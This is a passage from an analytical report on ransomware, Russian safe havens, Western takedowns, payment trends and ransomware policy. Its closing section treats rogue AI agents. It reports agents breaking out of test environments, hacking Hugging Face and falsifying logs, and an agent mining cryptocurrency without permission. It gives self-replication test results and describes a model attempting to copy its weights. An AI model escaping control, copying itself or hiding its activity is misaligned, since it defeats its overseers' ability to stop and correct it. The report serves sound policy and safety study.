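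Russia had 100,000 troops near the Ukrainian border when it arrested members of the REvil ransomware gang. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that many experts saw the arrests as an attempt to reduce tension. Morgan, an analyst quoted in Vumetric's *Russia arrests REvil ransomware gang members at request of US officials* (2022), thought Russia wanted to use them as leverage. If either explanation is right, the arrests were a diplomatic gesture and a poor guide to what a sincere crackdown could achieve.

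Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, 41 days after the raids. In April Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said the United States had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel. The REvil suspects stayed in custody, but the Russian authorities were now unlikely to get more American evidence about the foreign victims.

In June 2025 a Russian court found four REvil members guilty of trafficking in payment card data and sentenced them to time served, according to Recorded Future's timeline. Its main text wrongly says that the REvil members received suspended sentences, which normally means no time in prison. A Moscow court had ordered two of the four, Andrei Bessonov and Roman Muromsky, into custody in January 2022, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Says It Has Detained, Arrested Alleged REvil Ransomware Group Members* (2022). They had therefore spent more than three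 years in detention. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg had sentenced four other members to between four and a half and six years. These punishments are lighter than American ones, but they show that Russia sometimes imprisons hackers whose victims were foreign.

Recorded Future also dates the REvil arrests to 2023, but news reports described them in January 2022. It may have confused them with a REvil-related arrest in November 2023 that members of Black Basta discussed in their chats. The date matters because Recorded Future argues that Russia has actively managed its criminals since 2023 and lists staged arrests among the signs. The REvil arrests were the most elaborately staged, and the FSB announced them with video and a list of seized assets, but they took place a year before the supposed change.

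#### Did attacks fall?

Chainalysis traced $567 million in ransom payments in 2022, $416 million (42 per cent) less than in 2021, according to IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*. Payments rose to a record in 2023.

The fall in payments fits the timing of the arrests only loosely. REvil had lost its servers three months before the raids, so the FSB arrested members of a gang that was hardly operating. The invasion of Ukraine followed within six weeks. It divided gangs with Russian and Ukrainian members and made some victims worry that paying would break sanctions. From July 2022 the FBI also had secret access to the network of the ransomware group Hive and passed decryption keys to victims. The FBI estimated that this saved them $130 million, though some would never have paid. If Russian cooperation had caused the fall, we would expect payments to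 have recovered soon after the talks ended in April 2022. Annual totals are too coarse to test this, and nobody can separate the effect of the arrests from that of the war.

Analysts were unsure how the gangs would react to the arrests. Researchers at the security company Digital Shadows thought large groups might scale back to avoid the FSB, according to Dark Reading's *Ransomware Adds New Wrinkle in Russian Cybercrime Market*. Morgan, also at Digital Shadows, expected little effect, and he seems to have been closer to the truth. Leaders of some Russian-language forums had restricted ransomware business after the Colonial attack, but a new forum called RAMP opened to serve it. Recruiters were still advertising there in 2025.

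The episode shows that the FSB could find 14 suspects in several regions when its leaders wanted to. It is much weaker evidence of how years of such enforcement would affect cybercrime, because Russia tried it for only one day, against a weakened group.

### Takedowns without Russian help

In February 2024 British, American and other police took over LockBit's servers and leak site in an operation called Cronos, and used the site to mock the gang. LockBit was back online within days, though with much less business. In May police named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as its alleged leader. They had done almost everything they could from abroad, but they could not arrest him in Russia.

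The operation also damaged the trust on which ransom payments depend. A victim who pays to keep stolen files private gets only a promise in return. Police found that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete after victims paid, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, writes that many advisers had recommended paying because they thought LockBit had a strong financial reason to keep its word.

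Another large group, ALPHV, closed in early 2024 after police disrupted it. Its operators ran an "exit scam", disappearing with money they owed to a partner. Recorded Future reports that the collapse of LockBit and ALPHV was probably a significant reason payments fell in 2024, since newer groups could not match their scale.

Operation Endgame, the police campaign that later seized Cryptex's servers, attacked tools that many gangs share. Europol announced it in May 2024, and its first targets were loaders, programs that give criminals access to a computer and install other malware. A second large round followed in May 2025. Police seized servers and published videos aimed at individual suspects, hoping to frighten them or persuade them to inform on others.

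The criminals became more cautious. Recorded Future saw them urge one another to leave Telegram, demand deposits of about $5,000 from new affiliates and argue about who was an informer. One forum user wrote that legal work had become more attractive because large profits were hard to make and criminals risked decades in prison. Others disagreed, saying that crime still paid better in poorer countries. These changes make the business harder to run, but the posts don't show that many people left it.

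Suppliers recovered quickly when their owners stayed free. Police and Microsoft disrupted the infrastructure of the password stealer Lumma in May 2025. Its sellers moved to private channels and were openly advertising updates again on 29 August. One forum user thought Lumma's developers were probably safe in Russia, even if they had to share some of their income with officials. Another replied that their own side would turn on them once the money ran out. This is some of the better evidence for the claim that havens help groups survive, because the people who could rebuild the servers remained free after the takedown.

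The number of criminal brands also kept growing. Recorded Future counted 34 new extortion websites from May to December 2024 and 60 from January to September 2025, or about four a month rising to nearly seven. It found 192 new ransomware variants in the first period and 236 in the second, only a slight rise per month. Most of these variants came from leaked code, so producing one took little skill, and many probably never earned much.

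When one group closes, its affiliates can move to others. RansomHub went offline on 1 April 2025, and some researchers believe that part of it joined Qilin, whose number of victims had almost doubled since February. Displacement between gangs probably happens faster than displacement between countries because an affiliate can switch gangs without relocating.

### Payments and victims since 2021

The annual figures seem to conflict. In the table, payments and the share of victims paying come from Chainalysis. The bank reports come from FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. The 2022 figure for bank reports is FinCEN's three-year total minus the figures for the other two years. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

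| Year | Ransom payments traced | Share of victims paying | Incidents in US bank reports | Victims on leak sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | – | – | – |
| 2022 | $567 million | 78.9% | 1,206 | – |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 72.2% | 1,512 | – |
| 2024 | $892 million | 63.8% | 1,476 | More than in any earlier year |
| 2025 | $820 million | 28.8% | – | 50% more than in 2024 |

The 2024 and 2025 payment totals are from Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* lists the shares.

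The apparent 8 per cent fall in ransomware payments between 2024 and 2025 may not be real. Chainalysis raises its totals for past years as it identifies more criminal addresses. It first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it to $892 million. Its first estimate for 2025 was about 1 per cent higher than its first estimate for 2024, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million. The drop from 2023 is more certain, because even $900 million would be 28 per cent below the 2023 total.

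Listings can rise when fewer victims pay, because gangs then carry out more of their threats, as a speaker named Allan noted in SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less*. The security company Arete told Chainalysis that recycled listings, like those of Babuk 2.0, also distorted the count in 2025. FinCEN's count of incidents, which does not depend on what gangs publish, hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. But it reflects what American banks noticed and reported, so it misses many attacks that never led to a payment.

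The drop in the share of victims paying, from 63.8 to 28.8 per cent in one year, may also overstate the fall in payments. Chainalysis links the drop to the growth in claimed victims, which suggests that it divides payments by listings. If so, a 50 per cent rise in listings would cut the share to about 43 per cent even if as many victims paid as before. The rest of the drop would mean about a third fewer payments, which is still a large decline.

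Total payments barely moved because the typical payment grew, from a median of $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes the increase to more gangs going after larger victims. The Chainalysis report doesn't give that explanation, and it quotes Corsin Camichel, founder of the monitoring service eCrime.ch, as saying that attackers had turned towards small and medium-sized companies. Perhaps small victims increasingly refused to pay, so that larger payments made up more of those that remained.

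Coveware's own cases support the view that fewer victims are paying. *Ransomware payments hit record low* (Paganini, 2025) describes a six-year decline and reports that 23 per cent of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025. Where criminals stole data without encrypting it, 19 per cent paid, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. Coveware reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the overall rate fell to a new low and the rate for data theft alone fell to 15 per cent.

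A survey by the security company Sophos, *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), found no such decline. Of the organisations whose data criminals had encrypted, 48 per cent paid, close to the four-year average. Both results can be right because they cover different victims. Sophos leaves out victims of theft alone, who have the least reason to pay, while Coveware's clients have hired specialists who may help them recover without paying. A growing share of attacks involving only theft could lower Coveware's overall payment rate even if companies that can't open their files pay as often as before.

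A few cases also distorted the average in Coveware's latest figures. In the second quarter of 2026 the average payment rose by 176 per cent to $1.88 million, while the median fell by half to $150,000. The average rose mainly because a group called Silent Ransom stole confidential files from law firms and persuaded some of them to pay very large sums.

Together, the series show that criminals earned less in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023 but did not attack less often. Russian policy can explain little of the fall in income, since the leaders of the main groups remained free. Better backups, victims' distrust of the criminals' promises and Western takedowns are more likely causes.

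### What else keeps cybercrime going

Cryptocurrency is probably the most important other cause of ransomware's growth. It lets a gang in Russia receive millions of dollars from an American company within minutes, without a bank's approval. Cybercriminals also stole money without cryptocurrency, as they did through bank transfers in the Bullitt County theft, but they needed accomplices to withdraw the money, and banks could reverse some of the payments.

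Cryptocurrency also gives governments a way to disrupt crime, because companies that issue stablecoins, which usually track the value of the dollar, can often freeze them. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) estimates that stablecoins made up 63 per cent of illicit cryptocurrency transactions. That figure covers all kinds of crime, and a ransomware gang can still demand bitcoin, so freezing stablecoins would hurt the compounds' fraud business more than it would hurt Conti's successors.

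Weak defences also matter. In the 2026 Sophos survey, attackers encrypted data in 56 per cent of attacks, up from 50 per cent the year before. Only 34 per cent of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46 per cent of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Some attackers exploit software flaws, and malicious email was among the leading causes of attacks in the survey. Coveware found that many attackers now log in after buying a stolen password or persuading a help desk to reset one. Better software would not stop attackers who trick employees into giving them access.

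A new criminal also needs little money. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to Darkweb IQ figures in the Chainalysis report. The price was far lower after Operation Endgame's two rounds of takedowns than before them, whereas we would expect it to rise if the operation had made break-ins scarce. These figures don't show how the price moved in between. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to an oversupply of cheap access, much of it of limited use. Sellers of access received about $14 million in 2025, compared with $820 million in ransoms, so their customers could afford to pay several times as much.

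Low costs help explain why attacks no longer depend on a few large brands. Chainalysis cites counts of as many as 85 active extortion groups. In Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026, lone attackers had the largest share at 17 per cent, followed by ShinyHunters at 12 per cent and Akira and The Gentlemen at 8 per cent each. Nobody knows where all the lone attackers live, but someone working alone has less need than Conti did for a country where they can rent offices and keep staff.

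Finally, the business depends on victims' willingness to pay. In the earlier example, an affiliate expected to clear $40,000 from an attack and would pay $1 million to avoid prison. Halving the chance that his victim pays would cost him at least $20,000 per attack. To deter him as much through punishment, the police would have to raise his risk of prison per attack from 0.1 to at least 2.1 per cent. That would be very hard without Russian help, which companies don't need in order to make backups and refuse to pay.

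These causes work together, so it makes little sense to single one out as responsible for cybercrime. A ransomware gang needs a way into computer systems, a victim who will pay, a way to receive the money and a reasonable chance of staying out of prison. A haven provides only the last of these, and removing any of them would shrink the business.

### How much could Russian cooperation have achieved?

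Full cooperation from Russia would have meant years of arrests, trials and shared evidence, and Russia has not tried it. A rough calculation can set some limits on the effect. Russian-speaking groups take roughly 70 per cent of ransomware income. If all their members lived in Russia, all of them stopped and nobody replaced them, ransomware income would fall by 70 per cent, to about $250 million a year on the 2025 figures. If groups elsewhere took over half of the lost business, the fall would be 35 per cent.

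The first assumption is too generous, because some of these people live outside Russia. It is harder to judge how quickly others would take over, which in the reservoir model determines whether closing a haven has a lasting effect. After LockBit and ALPHV collapsed, new groups appeared within months and the number of listed victims kept rising, yet total payments had not returned to their 2023 level two years later. It seems harder to replace experienced organisations than to keep up the number of attacks. Russian police could also have arrested the people whom Western police could only name, so the damage from a Russian crackdown should have lasted longer.

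Ransomware income might therefore have been a third to two-thirds lower for several years. This is a guess, and the drop would have been smaller if affiliates outside Russia had proved good at building their own operations. The effect on cybercrime as a whole would have been much smaller, since the fraud compounds, Nigerian scams and North Korean thefts don't depend on Russian tolerance.

Hui and colleagues found that the convention worked better for a country when more of its network connections led to other enforcing countries. A defender of the eradication claim could argue that if every government joined and enforced it, attackers would have no safe place to work, and the benefits might be much larger than any study of partial cooperation can show. That is a fair argument for trying to close the havens, but even the study's largest estimate, for countries that enforced the whole treaty,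 left nearly a third of the attacks.

Ordinary criminals also risk arrest by local police when they could avoid it by working from a safe haven. In recent attacks on law firms, people working for Silent Ransom walked into the offices, pretended to be IT staff and copied files from the computers. As long as a stolen file can be worth millions and access to a network costs a few hundred dollars, some people will try, so eliminating cybercrime was probably never possible.

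## Whether safe havens led governments and firms to accept cybercrime

Public statements since 2021 show no clear sign that officials lowered their aims as arrests kept failing, partly because those aims were modest to begin with. We would expect lower aims if safe havens had led governments to accept cybercrime.

### Official aims since 2021

The Ransomware Task Force, a group of more than 60 experts from companies, government agencies, universities and non-profit organisations, published its plan, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Combating Ransomware* (2021), about a week before the Colonial Pipeline attack. The plan contained 48 recommendations under four goals: deter attacks, disrupt the ransomware business and reduce its profits, help organisations prepare, and help them respond. The task force thought the number of attacks could fall within a year if governments and industry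 carried out the whole plan, but it did not forecast an end to them.

The task force already saw havens as a central difficulty. It wrote that most ransomware criminals lived in countries "unwilling or unable to prosecute this cybercrime", and gave this as one reason why everyone else had to help. This is the most direct statement in these documents that unreachable offenders made other measures necessary. But the task force still wanted governments to use rewards and penalties to stop other states from sheltering criminals.

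Later progress reports from the Institute for Security and Technology kept the same language. *The Ransomware Task Force* (2022) described the recommendations as a way to deter and disrupt the ransomware business, and the 2024 edition again mentioned preparing for attacks and responding to them. The continuity isn't surprising, since both reports described the same 48 recommendations.

Governments were sometimes more ambitious. In a heading of its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration promised to "defeat ransomware", meaning that it would disrupt the gangs until the crime was no longer profitable. In October 2021 the White House first convened the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of countries that promised that year to use diplomacy to reduce safe havens. In 2023 dozens of its members declared that their national governments should not pay ransoms.

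In Britain, the Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) called ransomware the greatest serious and organised cybercrime threat. According to a government document on the UK Parliament website, the proposals aim to "break the ransomware business model, change victim behaviour, and harden the UK". Two of these aims concern victims, but the passage does not cite the attackers' immunity as the reason.

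American policy became more aggressive in 2026, and the White House treated foreign protection of cybercriminals as a reason to do more. In its March strategy, it promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversaries' networks, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program*. An executive order that month called for a plan to prevent, disrupt, investigate and dismantle criminal organisations that commit cybercrime, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*. Orrick's *White House releases cybercrime executive order and strategy document* (2026) notes that the order also described such groups as often having the support of foreign states.

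One of the strongest and most recent British promises appears in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), in which the security minister, Dan Jarvis, pledged to "put a stop to this extortion racket". The goal in the title is narrower, since Britain could achieve it even if gangs attacked other countries instead.

Governments and firms might have come to accept cybercrime before 2021, in which case these documents would be too late to show it. But ransomware was a much smaller business then. According to the task force, victims paid nearly $350 million in 2020, about four times as much as in 2019. A government that gave ransomware little attention in 2018 may just have thought the problem was minor.

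### From arrests to servers to victims

A defender of the thesis could reply that havens changed what governments do, whatever their strategies promise. On this account, police seize servers because they cannot arrest the offenders, and when the attacks continue, governments leave victims to protect themselves. The evidence for the first of these claims is good, but the evidence for the second is weak.

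Most leaders of Russian groups have almost certainly avoided arrest. The task force wrote in 2021 that most ransomware criminals operated with "near-impunity", and the enforcement record since then is mostly consistent with that.

Evidence also supports the claim that this failure led police to seize servers. Lyngaas reports that, with Russia still harbouring the hackers, FBI agents are going after the gangs' computing tools, some of which are outside Russia. The FBI's first public cyber strategy, released in September 2026, is consistent with this. According to Mondaq's *Declassified*, it provides for court-authorised remote surveillance and disruption when traditional investigative techniques are insufficient. Those techniques would be insufficient against a suspect in St Petersburg, for example.

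The FBI also uses sanctions and indictments against people in havens, partly because these stop them from travelling. In Duo's *Ransomware Safe Havens Reporting Inconsistencies Trouble Authorities*, the FBI's David Scott describes the job as making their lives "so miserable", but he concedes that opinions differ on whether such measures work against ransomware. But havens are not the only reason for these methods, since seizing a server can stop attacks at once, whereas a trial may take years even when the suspect is in the same country.

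It is much less clear that safe havens led governments to shift the burden to victims. Recorded Future writes that continuing attacks from Russia forced many governments to reconsider their policies on payments and reporting. This is the company's interpretation, and it quotes no official who gives that reason. The Cabinet Office notes that most groups targeting Britain with ransomware operate from Russia, but it justifies banning payments as a way to make attacks unprofitable, and requiring reports as a way to help investigators.

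Some of the attacks that put pressure on British ministers probably had nothing to do with a safe haven. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Ransomware attacks on UK businesses and organisations* (2025), a letter to the security minister, Dan Jarvis, concerned the attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover. The first three were blamed on Scattered Spider, some of whose members lived in Britain. Companies would need backups and careful help-desk staff even if every attacker lived in Britain.

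### Do victims expect an arrest?

A victim who thinks the police can do nothing has less reason to call them. If many victims think this way, the police receive less evidence and make fewer arrests, which seems to confirm the victims' belief. The Cabinet Office supports part of this argument by saying that failure to report attacks makes the criminals less likely to be caught. Establishing the rest would require surveying victims about whether they expected an arrest and whether this affected their decision to report.

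In 2025, Britain consulted on a plan to make victims notify the government before paying a ransom. According to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2025), 61 per cent of respondents thought the plan would be at least somewhat effective, but only 45 per cent thought it would help the police intervene and investigate the criminals.

The difference may mean that some respondents expected the plan to reduce payments without leading investigators to the attackers. But the question was about one proposal, so respondents could doubt that it would help investigators and still expect the police to make arrests by other means. The consultation is also weak evidence of what victims in general expect, because it received only 273 responses, from people and organisations that chose to take part.

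Although the respondents were pessimistic about arrests, 63 per cent of those who answered favoured a reporting duty across the economy. Victims can benefit from a report even if nobody goes to prison. The FBI gave Hive's victims their decryption keys, and it has a team that helps banks freeze fraudulent transfers. In Britain, more than 300 businesses voluntarily reported ransomware in the year before the December 2026 announcement, but it is unclear whether that is a large share of victims because the number attacked is unknown.

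### Payment bans and reporting duties

New rules on payments and reporting are evidence that governments have not accepted cybercrime, but only if governments bring them into force. The British entries in the table come from the Cabinet Office and Martin (2026), *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, and the Australian entry comes from Recorded Future.

| Measure | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
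|---|---|---|
| British payment ban | Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure may not pay ransoms | Announced; due to go into the National Security Bill |
| British reporting duty | Medium and large organisations report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, and disclose any payment | Announced; due to go into the same bill |
| British notification before payment | Victims outside the ban tell officials before they pay | Proposed in 2025; missing from the December 2026 announcement |
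| Australian reporting duty | Businesses with annual revenue above A$3 million report a ransom payment within 72 hours | In force since May 2025 |

The British government has therefore gone ahead with the ban but scaled back its other proposals. Officials had wanted every victim to report. They had also wanted a chance to stop any payment that would break sanctions, but under the new plan they would hear about such a payment only after it was made.

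Nearly three-quarters of respondents to the consultation supported the ban, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*, but the government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the rule. Jarvis had also said there would be exemptions for national security, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say* reported.

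The ban may not deter attackers much. The government will not publish a full list of the infrastructure operators it covers, and a spokesperson did not answer when Martin asked how the ban would deter gangs that cannot tell who is barred from paying. For example, if a gang expects a quarter of its victims to pay, a ban that covers a tenth of its victims would lower that share only to 22.5 per cent, assuming everyone obeys it and the gang cannot tell which victims are covered. Deterrence should work better for hospitals, schools and councils, which are easy to recognise. But CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules* reports that central government has a longstanding policy of not paying, so the law may change little for some victims.

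James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that gangs would probably target organisations outside the ban. He also warned that the ban could criminalise desperate victims, or leave those who obeyed it with long and expensive disruption.

A similar concern stopped the United States from banning ransom payments. Some officials in the Biden administration suggested a ban, but the government shelved the idea because it might harm certain victims, Lyngaas reports. The task force had also failed to agree on a ban in 2021, although its members thought that paying ransoms was harmful. In both cases, people accepted that some payments would continue because of the danger to victims, which would exist wherever the attacker lived.

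### Sanctions, offensive operations and letters of marque

Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office. Paying someone on a sanctions list can be illegal even without a general ban on ransom payments, but Martin reports that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026. The sanctions are therefore better evidence that the government disapproves of ransomware than that it is determined to enforce them.

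Governments have also given themselves wider powers to hack attackers' computers. Japan's Active Cyberdefense Law of May 2025 allows the authorities to break into hostile servers and disable them before an attack, according to Recorded Future. The law targets hostile computers generally, so it is not a response to ransomware alone.

In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme against criminal organisations that attack Americans from foreign jurisdictions. Federal law enforcement will use private companies to help with the operations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* reports that vetted companies may collect information from criminals' networks or damage their systems and data, but that companies doubt their legal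 protection and worry about their financial liability. A company that misidentifies an attacker could destroy an innocent business's data.

According to *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026), CNN called the participating companies "cyber privateers". The comparison is loose, because the companies would work under federal direction and their compensation is still undecided. Two bills in Congress come closer to the historical practice because they would revive letters of marque, the privateers' licences.

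Representative David Schweikert introduced one of these bills in August 2025. In his office's *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025), he argued that foreign governments backed criminal syndicates and that "our current tools are failing to keep pace". Uren (2025), in *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, liked the idea of using private hackers in some circumstances but predicted that the bill would not pass in its current form.

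Senator Mike Lee introduced the other bill on 15 July 2026. It would let the president license private hackers to attack foreigners responsible for cyberattacks on Americans, according to *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, 2026). Licence holders would post a bond, log their activities and keep part of the assets they recovered. The Senate sent the bill to its Foreign Relations Committee, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*. Lee's similar bill against drug cartels, introduced in December 2025, had not advanced by then.

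Lee's bill somewhat resembles the arrangement it is meant to fight. Licence holders could attack foreigners for profit, would have to spare American citizens, and would be protected from lawsuits over what their licence allowed. The bond, the records and the restriction to designated attackers are important differences, but they might not do much to reassure a Russian who was attacked by mistake.

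None of these proposals looks like acceptance. Schweikert cites foreign protection and failing tools, as the thesis would predict, but he concludes the opposite of acceptance. People can lose faith in arrests and become more willing to use force.

### Resignation and indifference

Being resigned to the attackers' freedom means doubting that the police will catch them, which is different from being indifferent to what they do. The FBI's shift towards targeting servers and relying on sanctions suggests that it is partly resigned to suspects in Russia remaining free, but it still indicts them and waits for them to travel.

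There is much less sign of indifference. The ministerial statement *Cyber Security and Resilience* (UK Parliament, 2025) describes the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which provides pathology services to the National Health Service. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. Ministers cited this harm when they set out new security measures, so they did not treat it as normal, though they may have responded too slowly.

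The evidence on whether firms and local authorities came to accept cybercrime is mixed. Baltimore refused to pay a ransom after an attack in 2019 and spent $18.2 million on recovery, while a school district in Mississippi paid $300,000, about 1.5 per cent of its annual budget. Payment rates have fallen among Coveware's clients but not in the Sophos survey, so many victims still treat a ransom as a cost they have to bear.

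Insurance and recovery budgets show that firms expect attacks, but not that they would spend less if Russia arrested its hackers. The task force listed insurance, the quality of backups, the cost of an outage and legal considerations among the factors that influence whether a victim pays, but did not mention the attackers' chance of arrest. A board that expected the police to catch the attackers within a year would still have to decide this week whether to pay.

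## Whether states might shelter or exploit rogue AI agents

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts over long periods outside the control of its developer or any authorised operator. If such an agent robbed people abroad, their governments would need the country where it was running to stop it, as they do with foreign cybercriminals. By late November 2026, nobody had publicly shown that an agent outside human control had kept itself running in the wild, or that a state had sheltered one. Any claim about how states would treat such agents is therefore a forecast based on a few incidents, some laboratory tests and the history of cybercrime.

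### Break-ins and break-outs

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents took part and that they falsified logs to hide their activity. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

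Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, points out in *On the Loose*, an essay for Hyperdimensional, that OpenAI's agents never copied their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The agents kept running on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have cut the power, and made no attempt to find other hardware.

Other incidents follow the same pattern. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sealed test environment but did not copy itself. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.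 Of these cases, this one comes closest to an agent funding its own operation, since mined coins can pay for hardware.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, calls such events break-ins and break-outs, and wrote in October that a full escape was still hypothetical. A foreign government can't protect an agent whose developer can switch it off, so the question of a haven arises only once the weights are running somewhere else.

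Some people have deliberately launched agents that are hard to switch off. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes Spore.fun, a platform where each agent issues a digital token to fund itself and runs inside a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. Even the person who launched the agent can't shut it down alone. Another agent, Truth Terminal, ran a social media account and obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters then launched a related coin whose total value briefly reached $1 billion.

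These projects show that an agent can attract money, but they are poor examples of agents surviving on their own. They depend on people who find them amusing or hope to profit from the tokens, and the owners of the machines they run on can still shut them down.

### Replication tests

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether 32 AI systems could copy themselves to another computer, giving each system access to a second machine and ten attempts. Eleven produced a working copy at least once. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

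Britain's AI Security Institute split the problem into separate tasks, such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that none of the seven models tested could do all the tasks. They were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but worse at installing themselves on computers and staying there.

In May 2026 the research group Palisade added a break-in to the task. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

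| Model and release date | Weights it copied | Success, all attempts | Success, leaving out refusals | Hardware needed for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% | Two H100 chips |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 72% | 81% | Two H100 chips |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% | Two H100 chips |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 15% | 33% | Two H100 chips |
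| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 7% | 19% | Two H100 chips |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 27% | 33% | One A100 chip |

The paper emphasises the rates that exclude refusals. These are a better guide to what a model can do when someone gets round its safety training, while the rates for all attempts better reflect what happened when researchers simply asked. Stronger models have appeared since May, so both sets of figures are probably out of date.

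In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. But if each step succeeded a third of the time, as in the main test, a chain of three steps would succeed about 4 per cent of the time.

The test was also much easier than a real attack would be. Each server had one simple weakness and no security software, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers with suitable chips and exploitable weaknesses.

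Anthropic has reportedly tried much cheaper hardware, but the only available account is an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, so the details may be unreliable. According to the newsletter, researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The system produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 300-word answer would take around 17 minutes. In a separate test, a larger model installed a smaller one on all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials, but the researchers had made the devices easy to access.

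All these tests measure ability, and the evidence about whether agents would copy themselves unprompted is more mixed. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents stating that its developer would make it comply with harmful requests. They also note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. Current models therefore seem to try to copy themselves only in particular situations or when a person prompts them.

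### Using an obedient model

A state can exploit AI without using a rogue agent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations. The operators told Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. The group broke into a small number of its targets. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that turned out not to work.

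GTG-1002 was a spying operation that used a commercial AI service. People chose the targets, and Anthropic was able to close their accounts. The case is relevant to whether states would shelter rogue agents mainly because a government that can get this much from a model that follows instructions has less need for a rogue agent.

Criminals also use AI agents that have human operators. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes one designed to carry out up to 100,000 actions without human approval and to run on other people's AI services at their expense. Researchers captured its instructions with a decoy but had no evidence of its use in real large-scale attacks, according to the Russian technology site iXBT Live (2026). The agent isn't rogue, because it has operators whom police could arrest if the operators' country allowed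 it. But a rogue agent could also run on other people's AI services to avoid paying for hardware.

### How an agent might support itself

METR's 2024 post *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* describes the wider danger. In this scenario, a developer loses control of a model's weights, or somebody releases them. Agents running on that model then earn or steal money, use it to obtain more computers, avoid being shut down and multiply. A large population of them could do serious damage.

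*METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automated summary by PulseAugur, reports METR's view that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of rogue AI agents. METR still gave a specific test for this threat lower priority than tests of general autonomy and the ability to adapt, which an agent would need for many other dangerous tasks.

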